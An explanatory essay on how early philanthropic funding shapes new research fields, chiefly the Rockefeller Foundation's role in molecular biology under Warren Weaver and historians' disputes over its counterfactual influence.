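# How early philanthropic grants shape a new research field: molecular biology, peer review, lotteries and AI alignment

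## How a funder can shape a new field, and what would show that it did

A philanthropic foundation is a private organization that gives away money, usually from a large endowment, for purposes its trustees choose. Some foundations pay for scientific research, and in some fields they did so before governments provided much money. According to *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from the science-policy center CSPO, US medical research depended mainly on a few foundations in the first half of the twentieth century. Rockefeller philanthropy put more than $1 million into medical research in 1902, while the federal laboratory that later became the National Institutes of Health (NIH) received $50,000 in 1904. By 2007 foundations supplied only about 4 percent of US spending on biomedical research. A new field can still depend heavily on private donors, as medical research did in 1902.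 For example, a few donors have funded AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not) since 2015.

Foundations mostly work through program officers, staff members who find, judge and recommend grants, often without an outside panel. The simplest grant they can recommend is a project grant, a fixed sum for a stated piece of work. Field-building is a more ambitious approach that pays for training, posts, meetings and institutions in order to create a research community. Candid's *Funding in Emerging Fields* gives one program officer's account of building the field of electronic media policy when it had no other major funder. The officer made early grants to organizations that might one day anchor the field, especially those with promising leaders, and brought them together to form a network. Before leaving,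 the officer gave a few of them large awards to distribute as grants of their own. The officer's early judgment of who looked promising therefore strongly influenced who would pick the next grantees.

Someone in that position might settle what a field studies for decades. Or the field might have gone the same way on anybody's money.

### Why young fields are sensitive to money

A young field has few researchers and few posts, so each grant supports a large share of it. If a funder hires five people into a field of twenty, they make up a fifth of the enlarged field.

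A new field also lacks agreed standards. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that scientists cannot judge new work without some consensus on what matters, which data and methods are acceptable, and what justifies a claim. For example, economists ask whether a study identifies a cause, and computer scientists ask whether a system beats the best existing one. Where researchers have no such standards, a program officer's taste has more influence.

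The best evidence is that grants matter more when scientists have few other sources of money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the financier George Soros offered its scientists emergency grants of $500, roughly a year's salary. The main condition was three publications in recognized journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists who just met that condition with scientists who just missed it, two groups that should otherwise be much alike. The final version (Ganguli, 2017) covers grants to more than 28,000 people and reports that they more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and kept people in science. By contrast, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) cites a study in which an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to roughly one extra paper over five years.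 Ganguli's explanation is that scientists in rich countries who miss one grant can often find another. However, Soviet science was not a young field, and a count of papers does not show which problems they addressed, so the result supports only the point about scarce money.

### Problems, methods and networks

A funder might determine which problems a field treats as important, which methods it accepts for working on them, or who knows and works with whom. Problems and methods together make up a research agenda. A funder can influence one of these three without influencing the others.

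*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), written for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, traces the rise of bioethics in the United States. The field's problems came from heart transplants and from scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and the medical profession mostly left them alone. Foundations paid for places where other people could work on them. Rockefeller money helped to start the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Early hires at the Kennedy Institute wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and students learned to reason from its principles as medical schools began to require ethics courses. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984,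 84 percent of schools did. Foundation money plausibly shaped the methods and network of bioethics a good deal, and its problems much less.

### From a grant to a field

The most direct thing a funder can do is choose among researchers who are already at work. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) used the acknowledgments in scientific papers to compare who paid for research on CRISPR, the gene-editing technology. Government agencies spread their money widely. Philanthropies concentrated on particular developments, and many of them backed the same work, led by Feng Zhang, on finding new DNA-cutting enzymes. (Acknowledgments cannot separate what each funder's money achieved.)

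Choices like that can also affect who gets funded later. Stavropoulou and Viney studied 814 people who reached the last stage of a competition for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council, about half of whom won. They weighted winners and losers to match on age, publications, past income and other factors, and found that the winners later brought in more research money. There was no detectable difference overall in publications or citations, although women who won did gain citations. If early money attracts later money even without better work, a field's first funder is also choosing some of the people later funders will back.

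Drawing in new people is harder. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* reports a study which found that few scientists move far from their first research focus, and that those who do tend to move gradually and take favorite topics along. A funder probably does best with recruits who can apply their old tools to the new subject. By the Rockefeller Foundation's own account, Warren Weaver found such recruits in the 1930s by persuading physicists and chemists that their best opportunities lay in biology. The choice of which discipline to recruit from therefore partly determines the new field's methods.

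Instruments presumably work in a similar way, since people who have learned to use an expensive machine look for questions they can answer with it. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014) summarizes a theory by the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, who list access to rare equipment among the resources that help a new intellectual movement succeed. They also expect movements to do better where members have sustained contact with potential recruits.

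Meetings supply that contact, and one study has measured the effect. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a US funder, runs three-day meetings called Scialogs, where about 50 early-career scientists join assigned discussion groups and then form teams to bid for grants. For one meeting, the scheduling software had produced many timetables that scored about equally well. In *Catalyzing collaborations*, Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021) took 2,500 timetables that the organizers could have picked and calculated how much time the eventual collaborators would have spent together under each. The real timetable gave them more time together than over 99 percent of the alternatives did, which would be unlikely if the assignments had no effect. Among people who had not known each other, sharing a small group multiplied a pair's chance of teaming up by 8.7.

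Three of that study's authors worked for the funder. The outcome was a joint proposal at the end of the same meeting, for money the host was offering, so it doesn't show whether the pairs were still working together five years later. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026), a follow-up on trios, found that half an hour in the same group of three was associated with odds of collaborating 22 times higher, but this is only a correlation. Still, a funder can evidently build part of a network by assigning seats.

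Funders also influence what fields are called. The first known use of "molecular biology" is in Weaver's part of the Rockefeller Foundation's 1938 annual report. "Artificial intelligence" comes from a proposal for a grant to fund a meeting. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, a group of mathematicians coined the term to help its program officers understand what they wanted to study. The officers found the subject "still difficult to grasp very clearly" but funded the meeting. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* describes how research on programs that manipulate symbols then dominated the field for decades and crowded out interest in neural networks. There is little reason to attribute this to the grant, because early computers were good at manipulating symbols and the resources that neural networks needed did not yet exist.

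Training students is the slowest way for a funder to shape a field and perhaps the most durable, because students become the reviewers of the next generation's proposals. Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers favor their own kind of work. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) found that NIH evaluators are better informed about projects in their own area and also biased towards them. But in a trial listed by the Innovation Growth Lab, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and to highly novel ones.

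### Ten prizewinners

A funder might use all of these channels and still change very little, because funders look for able people, who tend to do well anyway. The Philanthropy Roundtable credits the Rockefeller Foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting" molecular biology. That is a claim about the grants' counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them.

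In a hypothetical case, a foundation supports ten young researchers who later win major prizes, and its annual report lists all ten. Seven of them also had university or government money that would have paid for the same work, so they would have won without the foundation. The other three had no other funder, so the foundation's effect among these ten is at most three prizes. If each of the three had a one-in-three chance of finding another funder in time, the expected effect is two prizes.

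The foundation could have changed more than the number of prizes. Some of the seven might have worked on different problems if they had needed to satisfy only their other funders. In that case, the foundation altered the research agenda even if it added no prizes through them. Its support for the seven may also have freed a government agency to fund other researchers, so part of its effect would be on people who appear nowhere in its files.

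Researchers can estimate the effect of individual grants by using a cutoff like the one in the Soros program, or by awarding grants at random, as Azoulay and Li (2022) urge funders to consider in *Scientific Grant Funding*. Those designs compare scientists with other scientists, so they do not help much with a whole field such as molecular biology, which has no unfunded counterpart for comparison.

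### Why early choices might last

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later choices of the same kind more likely, even when the alternatives are just as good. The usual example is the width of railway track. George Stephenson built early railways to the width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle, and most of the world's railways still use it, although engineers have usually preferred a broader one. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that each new line gains by matching the width of neighboring lines.

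The economist W. Brian Arthur put the logic into numbers. Each newcomer chooses between two techniques, and the payoff from each depends on how many people have already adopted it:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technique A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from technique B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person picks A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. That choice raises A's payoff slightly and leaves B's at 4, so the next person picks A too, and so does everyone after that. If everyone had picked B, the payoff after ninety adoptions would have been 31 instead of 19.

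If the techniques are research methods, a funder who paid a little over twenty people to take up B before anyone had taken up A would lift B's payoff above 10, and newcomers would then choose it unpaid. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued against Arthur that if B is so much better, somebody with foresight has a reason to subsidize its early users, so such bad outcomes should be rare. A foundation could provide that subsidy. But Puffert replies that the real cases typically involve poor foresight. Foresight is scarce in a new field, so a confident funder could just as easily subsidize the worse method.

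Persistence alone does not prove path dependence. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the 16 percent of human genes reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. But the genes' physical, chemical and biological properties, such as how abundant their products are in the body, also predicted much of the variation in attention. Some genes were easier to study at the start and still are. Better evidence for path dependence comes from families of closely related genes, where the first member to be reported tends to have more papers than the second.

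### Reading the historical cases

Histories of philanthropy mostly cover fields that flourished. Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* reviewed a casebook of such histories and found few, if any, in which a foundation's strategy within its chosen area seemed crucial. A collection of successes can't show whether strategy mattered, because nobody knows how many failed programs looked the same. Muehlhauser's survey is more useful because it includes two fields that barely grew, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines). Philanthropists largely kept both going, so donors' money was present in failures as well as successes. Muehlhauser is unsure whether these fields stayed small because the ideas were unworkable or because their advocates courted the press too early and antagonized scientists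 in neighboring fields. Even for bioethics, where $10 million to $20 million seems to have achieved a lot, Muehlhauser suspects that growth would have been much slower without the money but finds it "hard to know for sure".

A funder's influence in any one case is easier to judge if we know what the funder paid for, what other money, posts and equipment the same people could have had, and what the field did after the funding ended.

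Soros's program shows why the last question needs care, because a program can change scientists' careers even if no other donor takes it over. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros cut back his foundation for Soviet science about three years after setting it up with $100 million, and that other donors had not stepped in with more permanent support. Ganguli nonetheless found lasting effects on the scientists who received grants.

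The strongest evidence that a funder shaped a research agenda is that the field keeps its problems and methods after new funders with different preferences arrive. If the work stops when the grants do, the funder was sustaining it but had not established a lasting agenda. If the work continues with money that was available all along, the funder probably mattered less than its admirers think. A field may also keep a problem because it is a good one, so a comparison with a country or neighboring field that the funder never reached is better evidence of its influence than praise from grantees.

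## The Rockefeller Foundation's program in molecular biology

Molecular biology explains living things through the molecules they are made of, such as proteins and DNA. In the early 1930s the subject had no name, and few physicists or chemists worked on it. By 1959 the Rockefeller Foundation had given almost $49 million to experimental biology, much of it to apply the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry to biological problems.

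Warren Weaver ran the program. He began as a mathematics teacher and became a foundation executive before turning 38, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Warren Weaver* (2024). He had never done biological research, as he admitted in a history of the program for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958). Weaver's work on the program is well documented, but historians dispute how far the program shaped the field.

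### How the division came to biology

Before 1932, three Rockefeller boards had given nearly $44 million to the natural sciences. Among grants that named a field, the physical sciences got almost four times as much as biology. The historian Robert Kohler shows in *The Management of Science* that little of the boards' money paid for research itself. Of the $16 million that one board gave to the natural sciences, only 1.6 percent went directly to research. Most of the rest went to buildings and endowments at a few strong universities. Foundation leaders feared being accused of dictating to science, and capital grants let the universities decide what to study.

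By the mid-1920s American universities had outgrown this approach, because a fixed endowment could no longer dominate all of academic science. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged most of the boards' work into one foundation with separate divisions. Fosdick wanted the foundation to concentrate on research and gave the officers in charge of each division wide freedom to choose a program.

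The natural sciences division could easily have chosen a field other than molecular biology. Its director in 1930, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, proposed basic research to support agriculture and forestry. If he had stayed, a good part of the same money might have gone to research on forests, but he resigned in August 1931. The foundation's president, Max Mason, was a mathematical physicist and looked for a successor in the physical sciences. He chose Weaver, a former colleague at the University of Wisconsin, who believed that the long-range future of physics lay in its application to biology. Kohler treats the choice of field as largely an accident of who was available and what they preferred.

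### The 1933 decision and the "Science of Man"

Weaver's first plan, from the autumn of 1932, covered biology, psychology, probability theory, the structure of matter, and the earth and atmosphere. Mason cut most of this, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934. They kept what Weaver called "vital processes", meaning the mathematics, physics and chemistry of living things.

The division had about $2 million a year, which Weaver thought too little to spread across all of science. Under the 1933 program statement, officers would therefore choose a field first and then look for leading people within it. Earlier officers had mostly looked for leading scientists and institutions, whatever they worked on.

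Weaver later explained the choice of biology by sorting scientific problems into kinds. Until about 1900, physicists did best with problems of two variables, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. They then learned to use statistics for problems with billions of variables, such as the average behavior of the atoms in a gas. Neither method suits living things, which involve a moderate number of variables that all affect one another, so a biologist cannot take out a heart and study it alone. Weaver called these problems of "organized complexity". On this view, the physical sciences would keep advancing without special help, while biology needed the money, and physicists and chemists now had tools fine enough to be useful there.

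Weaver made a grander case to the trustees. In his paper "The Science of Man" (November 1933) and a progress report the following February, he asked whether genetics could one day breed "superior men", whether people could bring sex under rational control, and whether psychology could become a tool for everyday use. Many people blamed the Depression on technical progress, and some called for a pause in scientific research, so a promise to understand human beings was easier to defend than more physics. Weaver also planned jointly with Alan Gregg, who ran the medical sciences division and was building a program in psychiatry. Kohler thinks this partnership protected Weaver's basic research, because trustees who wanted useful results could see it as groundwork for Gregg's program.

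Some of the trustees were still uneasy. The yield on the foundation's investments had fallen from 6.59 percent in 1929 to 4.21 percent in 1933, and one trustee wanted to spend a large part of the budget on studying crime. Fosdick led a review in 1934 and consulted a panel of outside scientists. The panel's chairman, Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, disliked the whole approach. He argued that such a plan would draw scientists into topics for the sake of the grants and make other research harder to pursue. He also found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should direct biology, and said that physical and chemical methods were general tools, hardly a new program.

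Fosdick accepted that the danger was real. If a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, he wrote, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. But he thought the question of planned research had been settled in 1928, and the reviewers mostly asked Weaver to be careful. The review's spending cuts even strengthened Weaver's position. The foundation stopped giving universities research money to spend as they liked, trimmed fellowships outside the chosen fields, and told officers to make the most of small grants for individual research within those fields.

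### Visits, diaries and small grants

Weaver and his officers chose grantees largely by visiting them. The Rockefeller Foundation later counted 531 visits in the first three years, to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries. The officers filled notebooks with what they learned and also kept diaries. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the diaries, describes Weaver's for 1935 and 1936 as a record of interviews and university tours, including a trip around Europe that took most of May 1935. At first Weaver relied on expert committees of the National Research Council to advise on grants and award fellowships. As he learned the field, he increasingly found projects and people himself.

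Weaver usually awarded project grants, which at first paid about $6,700 a year for three years to one scientist or a small group, often from different disciplines. The grant typically paid for applying a physical technique to a biological problem, and the university covered the overheads. Weaver had hoped to make larger grants to institutions too, but the Depression ruled them out. The project grant began as a compromise but suited him very well. It was too small to look extravagant, but large enough that trustees did not complain that money was being spread too thinly. Because each grant was for a specific project, Weaver could often influence the work discreetly. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, and 31 were in the United States.

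The foundation often renewed its grants, so a three-year award could turn into support for most of a career. Weaver mentions a biochemist who won a Nobel Prize 22 years after first receiving Rockefeller money and had received it for nearly all of that time.

Kohler describes Weaver's choice of fields as a kind of investment policy. Weaver spent little on nutrition because government agencies and drug companies already paid for it. Biophysics was an "orphan subject" with hardly any jobs, and building it up would have required the foundation to endow professorships and laboratories, which it was unwilling to do in 1938. Biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics were in between. They had departments, students and good problems, and the new physical techniques were likely to give striking results quickly. The program therefore depended heavily on posts that others were paying for.

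Kohler calls Weaver a "manager of science". Weaver set priorities across a large part of biology and chemistry, looked for weak points, and sometimes helped devise research before finding someone to do it. He did this without running a laboratory. Kohler argues that directors of the government agencies that later paid for most American science had less freedom, because their agencies were much bigger and relied on peer review, in which other researchers assess proposals.

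Weaver's outside view also affected who got the money. Few of the people funded under biochemistry and biophysics were biochemists in the usual sense. Most were chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians or other kinds of biologists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were largely missing. In 1936 Weaver told the foundation that a considerable part of the support had simply produced more research of the existing sort. He went further in his 1958 history, calling each grant "an experiment without a control".

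Fellowships were the other main tool. About 1,400 people held fellowships or scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture between 1932 and 1959, most of them to train abroad. Weaver thought this was probably the safest way for a foundation to spend money. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938) lists 81 fellows that year, from 17 countries, including 22 in biochemistry and 14 in physiology. The division also made 57 short-term grants, of between $350 and $7,500, to help people start or finish a project.

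### What the grants paid for

By 1938 the economy had improved and the grants had grown. These are some of the awards in that year's report:

| Recipient | Purpose | Sum | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | Operating on single cells with fine glass needles | $25,000 | 5 years | $5,000 |
| University of Leeds | X-ray studies of proteins | $51,000 | 5 years | $10,200 |
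| University of Rochester | Radioactive atoms for biologists | $35,000 | 3 years | $11,700 |
| Columbia University | Heavy atoms as tracers in the body | $71,500 | 5 years | $14,300 |
| California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Chemistry of biological molecules | Up to $300,000 | 6 years | Up to $50,000 |
| University of Chicago | Endowment for biological research | $1,500,000 | Permanent | – |

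The Leeds grant was for William Astbury, who ran a textile physics laboratory and had started with wool. He passed X-rays through a fiber and photographed the pattern they made. Such a photograph doesn't show the positions of the atoms directly, so the researcher has to guess an arrangement, calculate the pattern it would produce, compare that with the photograph and try again, sometimes for years. Astbury found that wool is elastic because its protein, keratin, consists of long folded chains that can be pulled out straight. He later extended many of these results to myosin, a protein in muscle. The foundation had supported him since 1934, but Weaver dates the keratin work to the early 1930s, so it was probably under way before the funding began.

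The Rockefeller Foundation already favored Caltech. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research* lists an earlier gift of $2.5 million for Caltech's physics, and the foundation had supported the chemist Linus Pauling in 1930, before Weaver arrived. In December 1937 the trustees authorized the six-year grant in the table. History of Information's *Warren Weaver Coins the Term "Molecular Biology"* reports that Pauling also received money in 1938 to study the structure of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood.

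The Caltech group began with small molecules. Robert Corey and colleagues measured the structures of nearly 20 amino acids (the units that make up proteins) and related compounds, and of at least 13 short chains of them. These measurements gave accurate dimensions for the chain in a protein, which limited the shapes it could take. Pauling and Corey used them to work out two common shapes, a spiral called the alpha helix and a "pleated sheet". The alpha helix seemed to fit what was known about myosin, in which Astbury's folded and extended patterns both appear. The foundation was therefore funding two approaches to protein structure, with the Caltech group working up from amino acids and Astbury's group starting with whole fibers.

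Other grants paid for the development of instruments. Theodor Svedberg, at Uppsala in Sweden, received one of the early project grants to develop the ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins a liquid at up to a thousand turns a second so that particles of different density separate. In 1936 there were only two high-speed analytical models, in Uppsala and London. The foundation paid for a third at the University of Wisconsin, and a year later helped Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia to develop an electric drive. By 1958 several manufacturers were producing ultracentrifuges, and people without special training could use them. The leading American model was not much larger than an upright piano.

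Weaver's history gives similar prominence to electrophoresis, which Arne Tiselius, also in Sweden, turned into a powerful method from the mid-1930s. A voltage across a liquid makes charged particles drift at different speeds, so that each kind gathers in its own band. Applied to blood serum, it separates albumin from several other proteins. (The history covers the whole movement in biology as well as the foundation's grants, so its list of triumphs is not a list of things Rockefeller money bought.)

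The foundation's officers did not always foresee the demand for an instrument. From 1941 the foundation made grants for electron microscopes, and then for laboratories that would each serve a whole university, because the officers assumed a university needed only one microscope. By 1958 a single department often had two or more.

The tracer grants show most directly how a physicist's discovery became a biologist's tool. Biochemists had been unable to follow food through the body because the body already contains large amounts of the same substances. Harold Urey at Columbia had discovered heavy forms of hydrogen and other common elements. Hans Clarke's group in the biochemistry department there built these atoms into amino acids and fats, fed them to animals and looked for the heavy atoms in the tissues. Cells treated the marked food like any other food. Rochester got its radioactive atoms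 from a cyclotron that the physics department had built for nuclear research. The grant paid for extra staff and supplies to run the cyclotron at night for the biologists and doctors, and seven other departments were soon using the atoms it produced.

In genetics, Weaver's division supported George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi's early work on eye color, and then Beadle's work with Edward Tatum on a bread mold in the early 1940s. Beadle and Tatum exposed the mold to X-rays and looked for strains that could no longer live without an added nutrient, such as the vitamin thiamine. A strain that needed thiamine had lost the enzyme for one chemical step in making it, and breeding showed that the defect was inherited. The damaged gene must therefore have controlled that step.

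### How much money, and how much of it was "molecular biology"

Weaver's division appropriated $88.3 million from 1932 through 1958. Experimental biology received $48.9 million, or 55 percent, and most of the rest went to agriculture, which the division took up in 1941. Biology's share was much higher in the 1930s. The 1938 report describes the natural sciences program as "confined almost entirely to experimental biology".

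Weaver kept some money for exceptional cases in other sciences. The foundation helped Ernest Lawrence build a giant cyclotron in California in 1940, and supported applied mathematics and early computing. It made only modest grants in meteorology because Weaver could not persuade the trustees to adopt even a minor program, which he later counted as a failure.

Small grants replaced endowments over the period as a whole, as the usual account holds. Of the $88.3 million, 62.5 percent directly supported scientists' research, while endowments and buildings together took under 8 percent. But individual years could differ greatly. In 1938 the division appropriated about $2.8 million, and more than half of it went to the endowment for Chicago.

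Most of the money also went to work that Weaver did not then call molecular biology. The program had earlier been called "vital processes", then "psychobiology", then "experimental biology". In 1937 Fosdick, by now the foundation's president, moved research on hormones, nutrition and sex to Gregg's division. Weaver was rather relieved, and took the opportunity to press for more organic and physical chemistry. The "Science of Man" gradually received less attention. When the name "molecular biology" first appeared, in the 1938 report, it was the heading for eight grants worth $310,900, or 11 percent of the year's total. Genetics, nutrition and organic chemistry had their own headings, and Pauling's institute was listed under organic chemistry.

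The long-run accounts are not much more specific. Weaver lists $23.4 million of the $48.9 million for experimental biology as basic support, without assigning it to a field. About $11.1 million went to branches of biology such as genetics and physiology, and $3.3 million to work combining biology with physics. Subtracting these and a small sum for mathematics leaves about $10.7 million for biology combined with chemistry. Calling the full $49 million, or $88 million, spending on molecular biology uses the term far more loosely than Weaver did.

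### Leaving for agriculture

The date given for the program's end depends mostly on what counts as an ending. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the program from 1933 to 1951, while Weaver, in his own history, treats the work up to the start of 1959 as one continuous program. After the Second World War, the National Institutes of Health, the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed services began to spend heavily on biology. CSPO reports that Weaver had not wanted federal money to become the main support for basic medical research, but that once it had, he presented a plan in 1951 to move the foundation's funds elsewhere. The foundation then cut its support for research projects in the United States, but in 1958 it was still making new grants for genetics, biochemistry and crystallography, many of them abroad.

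The foundation withdrew gradually. It gave large "definitive final grants" to about half a dozen groups, departments or universities with which it had long ties. A larger number of outstanding scientists got flexible grants for five or seven years. They could spend the money on any part of their research, draw up to about 50 percent more than the yearly average when they needed it, and keep whatever they had not used. The foundation had previously chosen projects to fund, but these grants let scientists fill gaps left by other funders. For example, a laboratory head could promise a young researcher next year's salary before another funder had approved the grant that would eventually pay it.

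The same division's agricultural work had been growing for a decade. In 1941 the foundation sent specialists to Mexico to see whether it could help farmers there. The resulting project cost $60,000 in its first three years and nearly $200,000 in the fourth, and the foundation later started others in Colombia, Chile and India. In the early 1950s Weaver urged the foundation to make this work a priority and to apply the new biology to plant breeding, which took the division back towards the subject Spoehr had proposed in 1930. The foundation now employed its own scientists to do much of the research, a change from Weaver's earlier method. By 1958 it had 18 staff members in Mexico working with about 104 Mexican colleagues, on land and in buildings that the Mexican government helped to provide.

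## Did Rockefeller money determine what molecular biology became?

Weaver thought this question had no strict answer. In the Rockefeller Foundation's 1958 history, he called it foolish to try to measure what the grants had accomplished, because the foundation's money was often only a small part of what a laboratory needed, and the scientists had supplied the brains. He hoped only that the foundation had been "some useful part of a general movement".

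The Rockefeller Archive Center credits the Rockefeller Foundation's interests and money with helping to shape research agendas. According to *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, historians have repeatedly given philanthropy, and Weaver in particular, a vital role in the field's early days. The historians Lily Kay and Pnina Abir-Am are more critical, but they disagree about how much influence the foundation had. Kay thinks it had a great deal and used it badly, while Abir-Am thinks it had much less influence over the new discipline than people suppose.

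### Fifteen laureates out of eighteen

The most impressive evidence for the foundation's influence is a count of Nobel Prizes. Eric Gilliam writes in *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* (2023) that 18 Nobel Prizes were awarded for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, and that the foundation had funded 15 of the winners. Weaver noted that its support had come, on average, more than nineteen years before the prize. Gilliam cites this gap against the suspicion that the officers simply backed people who were already famous.

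The 18 must be laureates rather than prizes, because the Nobel committees awarded only 24 prizes in chemistry and medicine in those years, many for unrelated work, and eight molecular biologists shared three of them in 1962 and 1965. The nineteen-year gap also can't apply to everyone, since James Watson was 34 when he won. Neither point weakens the count much. Fifteen out of eighteen is a high proportion, and the long gap suggests that the officers were good at finding people early.

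The main problem with the count is that it leaves out everyone who didn't win. In the 1930s the foundation was the main source of money for this kind of biology, and its officers had visited hundreds of laboratories. Suppose 80 percent of the able people in the field had received some Rockefeller money. We would then expect 14 or 15 of the 18 laureates to have received it even if the money had made no difference.

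"Supported" can also mean very little. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Medical Philanthropy Sprouts 61 Nobel Prizes* reports a wider count from 2013, with 47 laureates in medicine, biochemistry and health who had significant Rockefeller support before their prizes. For two laureates in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*, the listed support came before the prize but after the discovery. Karl Landsteiner classified human blood groups in 1901 and joined the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in 1922. Otto Warburg won in 1931 for work on an enzyme that cells use in respiration, and the listed grant helped to establish his institute in 1930.

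The Nobel count is decent evidence that Weaver's officers chose well. It is poor evidence of their counterfactual effect.

### Social control and the protein program

Kay's *Molecular Vision of Life* (1992) argues that the foundation changed the direction of biology for the worse. Kay takes the language of the "Science of Man" seriously. Max Mason described the program as having "the aim of control through understanding", a passage CounterPunch's *The Meaning of Life* (2017) quotes from Kay's book. Kay argues that the trustees wanted a scientific basis for managing human behavior, that eugenic goals significantly shaped the program's design, and that Caltech received so much foundation support because its leaders shared this outlook. Kay calls the relationship a "resonance" because the officers and the scientists already wanted compatible things, so nobody had to give orders.

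The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who had joined Caltech in 1957, reviewed the book with some anger in the institute's magazine, Engineering & Science (1993). He had known several of the people in it and found the idea that the foundation had manipulated them "close to ludicrous". When Kay answered that the book described a shared culture and not a conspiracy, Sinsheimer insisted in the magazine's *Letters* that nature and the available tools had set the course of the science, and that social agendas had hardly mattered.

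Sinsheimer is right that Kay's evidence about individual scientists is thin. Kay concedes that no written record shows the foundation's social aims directly motivating Linus Pauling in the 1930s. In a 1958 broadcast, Pauling said that people would have to find some way to purify the human "germ plasm" so that fewer children would be born with serious defects. The wording is alarming, but the remark doesn't show why he had studied proteins twenty years earlier.

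Sinsheimer defends his colleagues' independence, but a funder can shift a field without changing anyone's mind, by picking scientists whose interests already suit its purposes. To show that social views decided who got the money, though, Kay would need cases in which officers passed over equally good scientists who held the wrong views. The grants mostly paid for things like glass needles, X-ray work and cyclotron staff, and they continued after the "Science of Man" had faded. Mason and Weaver's talk of control probably explains more about how they persuaded the trustees than about what happened in the laboratories.

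Sinsheimer's explanation gives the foundation more credit than he seems to have intended. He lists the tools that made molecular biology possible, including X-ray diffraction, electron microscopes, isotopes and ultracentrifuges. Weaver's division had paid to develop or spread all of these. If the tools determined how fast the field developed, then the foundation sped it up by funding them.

Kay's claim about proteins is more specific and easier to test. Part of the book is titled "The Protein Paradigm", after the belief, common until the 1940s, that genes were made of protein. The belief was reasonable because proteins contain about twenty kinds of amino acid and come in enormous variety, while DNA contains only four kinds of unit, which many chemists thought repeated in a monotonous pattern. DNA therefore looked too simple to carry instructions for a whole organism.

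The foundation put money behind this belief, though it didn't invent it. In 1945 Pauling and George Beadle sent the foundation a fifteen-year, $6 million plan for pursuing the "central problems of biology." Drawing on Kay's research, García Deister (2011) reports in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular* that proteins were then central to the program. By then, experimenters in New York had published good evidence that genes were made of DNA.

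Kay also thought the molecular approach had drawn attention and money away from other parts of biology, such as how embryos grow, how cells organize into organs, and how species adapt. Sinsheimer replied that these subjects were by then advancing quickly because of molecular methods. They could both be right, since a field can neglect a problem for thirty years while it builds the tools that eventually solve it. These subjects still received some grants. The Archive Center's list of major grantees includes Alfred Kühn, for work on development and evolution, and Boris Ephrussi, for work on embryos.

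### Abir-Am and the 1984 exchange

In a 1982 critique in *Social Studies of Science*, Abir-Am called the foundation's transfer of techniques from the physical sciences the "colonization" of biology by physics, according to García Deister's summary. The transfer did speed up the study of life at the level of molecules. But molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s, long after governments had replaced foundations as the main patrons of science. Steady Rockefeller funding in the preceding decades does not show that the foundation created the discipline.

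Four scholars replied in the same journal in 1984. John Fuerst argued that physics had given biologists techniques and had also defined which problems counted as molecular biology. Edward Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques had been central. In his own 1982 account, he had described the foundation as trying to select problems, experimental systems and methods together, and so to change what biologists would accept as an explanation. Ditta Bartels discussed whether the funding policy had succeeded, and Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling. Abir-Am answered that Fuerst and Yoxen had mistaken the officers' philosophy for their policy. The officers may well have held a slightly old-fashioned belief that the physical sciences would explain life, she argued, but they organized the transfer of techniques.

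Part of this dispute is about what "molecular biology" means. The foundation was central if the term means the practice of studying living things with physical instruments, but it looks much less important if the term means the 1960s discipline concerned with DNA and the control of genes.

Fuerst and Yoxen still have a point under the new definition, because instruments can influence which questions people ask. Weaver more or less conceded this in 1958, when he cited the biochemist George Wald's view that a biologist should ask how any feature of an organism works, what it does for the organism, and how it came about. Weaver admitted that his own report dwelt on the first question, and called that a weakness.

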